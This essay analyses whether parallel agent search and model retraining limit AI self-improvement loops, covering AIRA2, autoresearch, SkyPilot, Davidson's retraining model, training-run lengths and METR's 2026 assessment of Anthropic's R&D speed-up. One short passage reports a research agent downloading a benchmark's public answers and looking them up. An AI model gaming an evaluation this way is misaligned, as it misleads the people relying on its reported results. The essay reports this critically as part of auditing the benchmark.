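*AIRA2* also reports that eight GPUs lead one GPU by 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and by 7.5 at 144. A single GPU would need to run for 96 and 144 hours to reach those totals, but every run stopped after 72. The comparison seems to use the single GPU's 72-hour score at both points, because the per-task scores for eight GPUs after 12 hours (96 GPU-hours) average about 68.8, which is 5.3 points above that score. The fitted formula predicts that the single GPU would have gained another 2.8 points between hours 72 and 144, which would reduce the 7.5-point lead to about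 five. The claim that parallel search becomes steadily more efficient than serial search therefore rests partly on comparing runs with different GPU-hour totals.

### When a longer search stops helping

Extra time helped only when the scores were reliable. In the main experiments, the coordinator set aside a tenth of the labelled data to score candidates and another tenth to choose the final program. Both splits stayed fixed, and the agents never saw the answers. In a comparison, each agent instead chose its own test data and reported its own score, as was common in earlier systems. With that method, the eight-GPU system scored 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72.

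Earlier researchers blamed similar declines on overfitting to the test data, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute them mainly to noise. An agent that happens to draw easy test data gets a high score, and the search then builds on its program. A bug can do even more damage. In one case, an agent compared text labels with number labels, and the scoring function returned a perfect score for any predictions. A search that used this score would have kept the program as its best for the rest of the run.

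With fixed hidden tests, performance kept improving even when the researchers chose the final program by the same score that guided the search. Choosing by the score on the unseen tenth of the data made little difference. This is good evidence against memorization over 72 hours, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that real overfitting may return with more compute. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show whether fixed splits, hidden answers or independent scoring helped most.

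Hiding the answers from an agent also doesn't help if the same answers are public. On a separate set of 20 research problems, AIRA2 beat the published record on 11, but a manual audit found that only six of those results were clean. In the worst case, an agent downloaded the answers to a set of finance questions and looked them up.

### Autoresearch and the five-minute test

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, built a much simpler research loop called autoresearch. A coding agent edits a single file of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. Each training run lasts five minutes and is scored in bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The agent keeps a change only if the score falls, so the search has one worker and one parent.

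Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these cut a larger model's training time by 11 percent. This result is a useful check on the five-minute test, although the larger model was still fairly small.

About one experiment in 35 succeeded. Under the earlier rule, a sensible number of parallel tests is near 1/p, so around 35 GPUs could have done useful work in each round, and fewer at the start, when improvements are easier to find. Karpathy expects many agents to work in parallel, with the best ideas moving on to larger and larger models, much as in the search for Lion.

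### Sixteen GPUs in one night

SkyPilot, which makes a tool for running jobs on rented machines, gave the same task to one agent with 16 GPUs. The agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours, and about 700 gave valid results. The 16 GPUs ran about 90 experiments an hour. One GPU runs about ten, because setup and the agent's thinking take about a minute per experiment. According to SkyPilot, the run cost $9 for the language model and $300 for the GPUs.

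The agent typically tested 10 to 13 variants at once. When it tried six widths for the network in a single round, it saw at once that wider was better, which took five minutes instead of 30. Progress then slowed:

| Experiments | Best bits per byte at the end |
|---|---|
| Start | 1.003 |
| 1–200 | 0.981 |
| 200–420 | 0.977 |
| 420–560 | 0.975 |
| 560–700 | 0.974 |
| 700–910 | gains below 0.0001 per experiment |

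Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were faster H200s. The agent noticed that identical settings scored about 0.005 better on an H200, which completes about 9 percent more training steps in five minutes. It began screening ideas on the H100s and confirming the best on the H200s, and found that the ranking sometimes changed. The 0.005 difference is larger than the agent's total gain after experiment 420, so the faster chips may account for part of the overall improvement.

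SkyPilot's main claim is that the 16 GPUs reached their best score nine times sooner than one GPU would have, in eight hours instead of 72. The 72-hour figure comes from a simulation. One GPU running ten experiments an hour would complete 720 in that time, almost exactly the number of valid experiments in the parallel run. The simulation therefore seems to run the same experiments one after another, which would make the ninefold figure the ratio of 90 experiments an hour to ten. A real agent working in sequence would see each result before choosing the next experiment, so it might need fewer. SkyPilot also ran the comparison only once and has a commercial interest in the result.

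A single autoresearch agent's run on the same task, reported in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), provides a rough check. The agent's score went from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 65 experiments, or about six and a half hours at ten an hour. SkyPilot's agent reached that level between its 200th and 420th experiments, about two to four hours into the run. That suggests a speed-up of two to four times, not nine. The two runs had different starting scores and mixes of GPUs, so even this range is uncertain, but it suggests that many of the parallel experiments added little.

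### Parallel jobs that made an agent worse

Managing more jobs can also confuse an agent. ResearchGym contains five problems from recent award-winning papers, with each paper's own method removed, and agents try to beat the methods that remain. Garikaparthi and colleagues scored each agent's result as a fraction of the original paper's. An agent based on GPT-5 averaged 0.394 and completed 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks. With a tool for launching several training runs at once and checking on them later, it averaged 0.132 and completed 11.2 percent.

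On a reinforcement-learning problem, the agent launched three jobs, saw empty log files, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes. In other cases it waited on jobs that had already crashed. It spent its time managing the runs instead of trying more ideas.

This is limited evidence against parallel search. All the jobs ran on a single GPU, so running them together gave the agent no extra compute, unlike SkyPilot's agent. The results also appear to come from one run per problem, and the agent's scores varied greatly between runs even without the tool. The agent also used GPT-5, a 2025 model, and SkyPilot's later agent kept 16 machines busy without such trouble.

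The ResearchGym agent usually stopped improving after about nine hours, and extending its best runs by 12 hours did not help either. Garikaparthi and colleagues link this to the agent losing track of its work as its record of the session grew. AIRA2 avoids this problem by giving each new change to an agent that starts from the parent program, so a long search does not require a long session.

### Later tests of parallel research

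Gao and colleagues tested a more organized form of parallel search on the five-minute task. Their system has nine agents that form teams, criticize one another's proposals before using any GPU time, and record every failure. It reached 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. When both started from a model that the teams had improved to 0.9777, the teams found seven more improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100.

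Sharing was essential to this. When the agents worked independently with the same total compute, their best score was 0.9833 instead of 0.9777, which agrees with the AIRA2 result. However, Gao and colleagues also got 0.9833 when the agents shared everything but could not reorganize their teams, so sharing results is not enough on its own.

These comparisons count experiments, not hours. In wall-clock time, Gao and colleagues found that two GPUs made each experiment 1.52 times as fast on average and four made it 2.18 times as fast, because the agents' thinking does not speed up with more GPUs. If thinking takes a share f of the time and the rest divides evenly among k GPUs, the speed-up is

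1/(f + (1 − f)/k).

With f = 0.3, this gives 1.54 for two GPUs and 2.11 for four, close to the measured values, and it can never exceed about 3.3. An agent can avoid this limit by planning new experiments while others run, as SkyPilot's did. Discussion among agents also takes time. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compared two teams on a version of autoresearch that runs on one smaller GPU. A team that proposed several changes in parallel quickly collected small gains, while a team of experts that discussed each change first completed fewer training runs within the short time limit.

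Parallel search has also helped in robotics. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each of several agents its own physical robot and let the agents copy successful training recipes from one another. Adding agent-robot pairs sharply reduced the time needed to find a reliable way to control the robot.

When tests take longer, the agents' thinking time adds little to the total. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which agents tried to improve the later stages of a language model's training. The agents spent 3.6 percent of their session time reasoning and 87 percent waiting for jobs to finish. The GPUs were idle waiting for an agent for less than 1 percent of their hours, and GPU use made up about 91 percent of the $11,800 cost. Instant reasoning would have shortened the sessions by less than 4 percent, unless the agents also chose experiments that were faster or more likely to succeed.

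## Davidson's retraining model: how fast could a self-improvement loop turn?

The research agents described above tested their ideas in minutes or hours. Training a new frontier model takes months, and a self-improvement loop that changes the model itself has to wait for that training. This seems to severely limit serial depth. If each generation must train for 90 days, only four generations fit in a year, however many machines a laboratory owns. With 30-day runs, twelve fit. The winning agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine was six generations deep, which would take about a year and a half at 90 days each.

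Tom Davidson examined this argument in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note published by the research group Forethought. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems have taken over AI research and software progress keeps speeding up without extra hardware. Davidson concluded that retraining would slow this acceleration but not stop it. Forethought describes the note as rough and asks for feedback.

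### Five doublings become six

The cap of T/τ generations stays fixed only if the evaluation time τ does, and better software can shorten a training run.

Say that software doubles when a laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Davidson uses a standard growth model, in which the software level S rises as a power of all the research done so far, R:

S ∝ R^r.

Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the research they complete per day grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of software is r times the daily research divided by R, so it is proportional to S/S^(1/r), or S^(1−1/r). The pace of progress therefore doubles each time software has doubled

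N = r/(r − 1) times.

If r is one or less, progress never accelerates. Davidson's median estimate is N = 5, which corresponds to r = 1.25, but he thinks N could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

In this model S reaches infinity after a finite time. If the first doubling would take a time D at the initial pace, the total is

N · D / ln 2.

With N = 3 and D = 1.2 months, the formula gives 5.2 months. Real software would reach some limit before then, so the formula is best read as the time until progress becomes extremely fast.

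Now suppose that every generation consists of two steps, improving the software and retraining the model. Doubling the pace requires halving the time each takes. Five doublings of software halve the research step, as before. To halve the training step, the laboratory uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model on half the compute, instead of a better model on the same compute. It now takes six doublings before the pace doubles, and since the total time is proportional to N, the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. The delay is proportionally larger when progress would otherwise accelerate faster. At N = 1, the extra doubling makes the process take twice as long.

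Suppose that runs follow one another without a break, that the first takes 90 days, and that each generation doubles software once. Each run is then about 11 percent shorter than the one before, so five generations fit into the first year instead of four, and about 14 fit into the second. However many runs there are, they take no more than about 825 days in total. Shorter runs therefore remove the cap in principle, but they hardly help in the first year.

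### A hundred-day run in a spreadsheet

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, one with retraining and one without. Both start on the day a laboratory finishes training the first AI system that can do all AI research. That training run took 100 days and 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Software then doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025.

In Davidson's model without retraining, every improvement takes effect immediately, and all the compute goes into research. With retraining, half goes into research and half into continuously training the AI. Better algorithms make each new training operation worth more than the old ones, and Davidson calls the total effective training compute. The AI's productivity grows in proportion to this total.

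The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity. Davidson did not report a result for N = 2 with the shorter run.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles (N) | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take a little over three times as long when the first training run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long when it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months, unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or laboratories can make large gains without retraining.

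Davidson's text and table give different figures for the growth of effective training compute. In the text, it more than triples after 100 days and grows a hundredfold after 200, while in the table it grows 2.5-fold and 13-fold. The table fits his assumptions better. Half the compute adds 0.3 × 10²⁹ operations in the first 60 days, and these count a little more than double on average because software improves fourfold over that period. Effective training compute should therefore total about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations after 60 days, close to the table's 1.6 × 10²⁹.

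The spreadsheet delays are far longer than the theory's 20 percent because the two have different starting points. In the theory, training runs have been getting shorter all along, so a 100-day run has shrunk to about ten days by the time progress is ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, the run still takes 100 days when AI systems take over the research, and new training needs a long time to outweigh what the model has already received. Davidson thinks the spreadsheet fits better if automation arrives suddenly, and the theory if it arrives gradually.

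Giving research only half the chips doubles the initial doubling time D and, by the formula above, the total time. With N = 3, this lengthens the process from 5 months to 10, which accounts for the whole delay in the 30-day case. If the spreadsheets work as Davidson describes, the long first run adds only the remaining six months in the 100-day case, so much of the delay that seems to come from waiting for training comes from research having fewer chips.

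Neither spreadsheet requires a laboratory to restart training from random weights, since the continuous version keeps adding to the same total. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil made a version that does. Starting each model from scratch would probably slow the loop.

### Can more processors shorten a run?

Davidson's theory depends on the assumption, which he states only in passing, that a laboratory can finish training sooner by spreading it over more processors. He accepts that if a laboratory cannot do this, retraining could slow progress much more.

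Each training step needs the weights from the previous step, so extra processors cannot add steps. They can only raise the batch size B, which makes each step's gradient estimate more accurate.

To see how much a more accurate estimate is worth, let |G|² be the squared length of the true gradient and V the variance of an estimate from a single example. Averaging over B examples reduces the variance to V/B. If the error surface has curvature h, a step of size η lowers the error on average by

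η|G|² − ½hη²(|G|² + V/B).

With the best choice of η, this equals

(|G|²/2h) · 1/(1 + B*/B), where B* = V/|G|².

The number of steps needed is therefore proportional to 1 + B*/B, where B* is called the critical batch size. Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps when B is far below B*, but saves very few steps when B is far above it, because the estimate is already accurate. At B = B*, training takes twice the minimum number of steps, so even unlimited processors could only halve the training time.

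The table applies this to a 90-day run, assuming that each step takes the same time when processors and batch size grow together.

| Processors | Days, if the batch starts at a tenth of B* | Total compute | Days, if the batch starts at B* | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 90 | 1× | 90 | 1× |
| 4× | 29 | 1.3× | 56 | 2.5× |
| 10× | 16 | 1.8× | 50 | 5.5× |
| 100× | 9 | 10× | 45 | 51× |

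A laboratory that already trains near the critical batch size would need ten times the processors to cut a run from 90 days to 50, and could not reach 30 days with any number of processors. The cap of four generations would rise to eight. A laboratory training far below the critical batch size could cut its runs to a few weeks at modest extra cost. Laboratories seldom publish the figures needed to tell which case applies to their largest runs.

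The critical batch size rises during training as the true gradient shrinks, so larger batches become useful late in a run. A different optimizer can also change the best batch size, as Lion did.

How much a software gain shortens a training run also depends on the kind of gain. An algorithm that learns the same amount in half as many steps halves the run time on the same machines. An algorithm that needs the same number of steps but half the arithmetic in each may shorten the run by less than half, because processors may still take as long to exchange results.

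### Runs have been getting longer

Davidson put the length of a frontier training run in early 2025 at about three months. The research institute Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that their training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Since 2018, longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute, and the rest has come from sources such as more and better chips.

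Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not pay, because a laboratory that waits can start with better algorithms and chips. A simple model reproduces the figure. Suppose the value of a day's computing grows at a continuous rate g, and a model must be ready by a fixed date. A run that begins a time T before that date is worth T·e^(−gT), relative to computing at the later date's efficiency. This is largest at

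T = 1/g.

Epoch AI assumes that software improves threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Extrapolating its trend backwards gives typical runs of about 4.4 months in May 2025, already longer than Davidson's three months, and 6.1 months in May 2026. These figures are not measured lengths of particular runs.

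So far, training runs have grown longer, while Davidson's theory needs them to get shorter. But the same formula implies that they should shrink if software progress speeds up. With software doubling every month, as at the start of his spreadsheet, the best run length falls to about 42 days. A laboratory that kept to 100-day runs at that pace would be training on badly outdated algorithms by the end. This supports his view that runs would get shorter during a gradual acceleration, if parallel training allows it.

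According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that three unreleased models finished training in 2026, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. Runs of about 90 days could not have finished this close together unless they overlapped.

Overlapping runs deliver new models more often, much as an asynchronous search delivers more results, but they do not lengthen the chain of generations. A model that finished three months of training in October began around July, so the September model could not have helped plan its run. The September model could have helped later, for instance by fixing problems during training.

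### Research that does not wait for the next model

In Davidson's theory, research stops while a model trains. In practice, researchers keep working during training, which removes some of the waiting. He estimated in 2025 that one to two years passed between frontier models, while training took about three months. If the gap is 12 months, research takes up nine of them. Producing generations twice as fast would then require research to go three times as fast, and even instantaneous research could speed them up only fourfold. With a 24-month gap, the limit is eightfold. Overlap makes the limit easier to reach but does not raise it, because an improvement that needs a new model still has to wait for a full training run.

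Most research does not involve a full training run, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10 percent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a released model. If a typical experiment takes two days, 45 can be done one after another during a 90-day run. The next run can then include dozens of successive improvements, although it is only one model generation later.

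This works only if results from small experiments hold at full size. Lion's search showed that progress on a small task can stop carrying over to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence of a more general bias. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text) cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over three years, those rates compound to factors of nearly 16 and about 3.4, so small tests would have missed much of the benefit.

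In an extreme version of this idea, which Cunningham and colleagues set out in an appendix, capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

C = min(A, T) · T.

With T = 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises C from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 does not raise C further until the laboratory has more training compute. A fast loop of small experiments could then produce excellent algorithms that no available training run is large enough to use. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less restrictive explanation. Training compute has grown quickly, so researchers mainly had reason to look for algorithms that work at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might find different ones.

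Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weakest and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

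A laboratory can also improve an AI system without retraining it from scratch. Davidson's version without retraining applies to better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model, and perhaps also to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The Darwin Gödel Machine made all its gains without retraining, and population-based training avoids fresh starts by reusing partly trained weights. If enough progress came from these sources, the five-month figure in Davidson's table would be more accurate than the 16-month one.

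Such gains may run out sooner, though. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, which can get at most twice as fast. They also show how a loop stalls when AI speeds up only one part of the work, just as the agents' thinking time limited how much time extra GPUs could save. If tools and prompts could improve but training stayed fixed, a loop that never retrained would progress quickly at first and then slow down.

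### Whether the loop accelerates at all

Davidson asks how much retraining delays an acceleration that would otherwise happen. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current AI is strong enough to start one. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or compute. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

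- the return to research, which is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. They take both to triple every year, which gives a return of 1.
- the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, they estimate about 6.5 points for each e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in efficiency.
- the effect of capability on research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

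The product exceeds one if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For comparison, they consider Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate were accurate and the earlier model had not raised their productivity, the gain would be (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent per point.

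That estimate may already be out of date. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model in autumn 2026 estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would meet the 15 percent threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. But the estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and Cunningham and colleagues expect research output to rise less than people's speed on individual tasks.

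Their condition for acceleration does not include the length of a training run. A laboratory that meets the condition could still accelerate slowly if each new model takes months to train, and one with very short runs could never accelerate if each new model helps too little with the next.

Their model includes limits on compute. AI agents, experiments and final training runs all draw on the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If new ideas are useless until tested, and tests need chips, extra agents eventually add little. Earlier attempts to measure how well extra labour can replace experimental compute were inconclusive. In a METR note (2026), two of the researchers write that shortages of data, training compute, experiments or compute for running agents could each end an acceleration,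 but they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

### Thirty thousand agents and a twofold acceleration

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. A human still supervised that work, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

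The number of agents is not an offspring number λ, because the agents did many different jobs and were not all proposing variants of the same thing. Other measures are closer to research output. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone would make researchers more than twice as productive if the code were as good and as concise as before. Others at METR, the nonprofit that published his analysis, disagree.

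Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is and should not be read as a real training speed-up, so the result does not imply that a 90-day frontier run could be cut to less than two days. It does show that agents can greatly shorten some small experiments, and so run more of them one after another in the same time.

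Until November 2026, the public evidence did not show that all this activity had doubled the speed of progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. METR then examined internal data and interviewed staff for 11 weeks. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative.

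METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Several analyses reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* show how much this estimate depends on the method.

| Estimate | Rate of progress relative to the earlier period |
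|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2×, plausibly 1.3× to 3× |
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same scores under other choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| Toby Ord's reading, with a one-time jump for Mythos | 1.4× |

Ord, a philosopher, argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-time jump in ability without changing the underlying speed of progress. METR suggests that the figure may be lower with other developers' models because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

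METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls the figure uncertain. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and reports that METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, Anthropic has since written in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, a judgement based partly on what it expects from its next models.

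A twofold acceleration is compatible with Davidson's model. A fixed three-month training run would cap acceleration at fourfold to eightfold, so it would still allow a twofold one. His spreadsheets start later, when AI does all the research and progress is ten times as fast.

### Waiting for tests or waiting for chips

The 2026 figures also cannot show what will limit the loop next. If chips were plentiful but each round of research had to wait for a long test to finish, adding agents would produce far more code and only somewhat faster progress. The result would look the same if tests were short but agents had to queue for chips. Slow human review would have a similar effect, and Anthropic reports that reviewing the growing volume of code has already become a bottleneck.

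If time limits the pace of research, doubling the chips would change little, while halving the length of a test would allow twice as many rounds. If compute is the limit, doubling the chips would speed up research. If review is the limit, neither change would help much. The AIRA2 experiments varied workers and time separately, but Anthropic's agents, models and chips all changed during the same months, and nobody repeated the company's research with different amounts of each.

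METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a steady supply of chips could still limit the next acceleration. Training compute also combines the number of chips with serial time, which need to be separated, because a run's total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they work. A laboratory that trains a larger model for longer changes both at once.

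METR saw data that might have helped, but outsiders cannot check it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reason given by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

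Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that would measure the compute limit. A laboratory could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To test Davidson's limit as well, the laboratory would have to vary, or at least record, how long its experiments and training runs take and how long finished ideas wait for the next run to begin.
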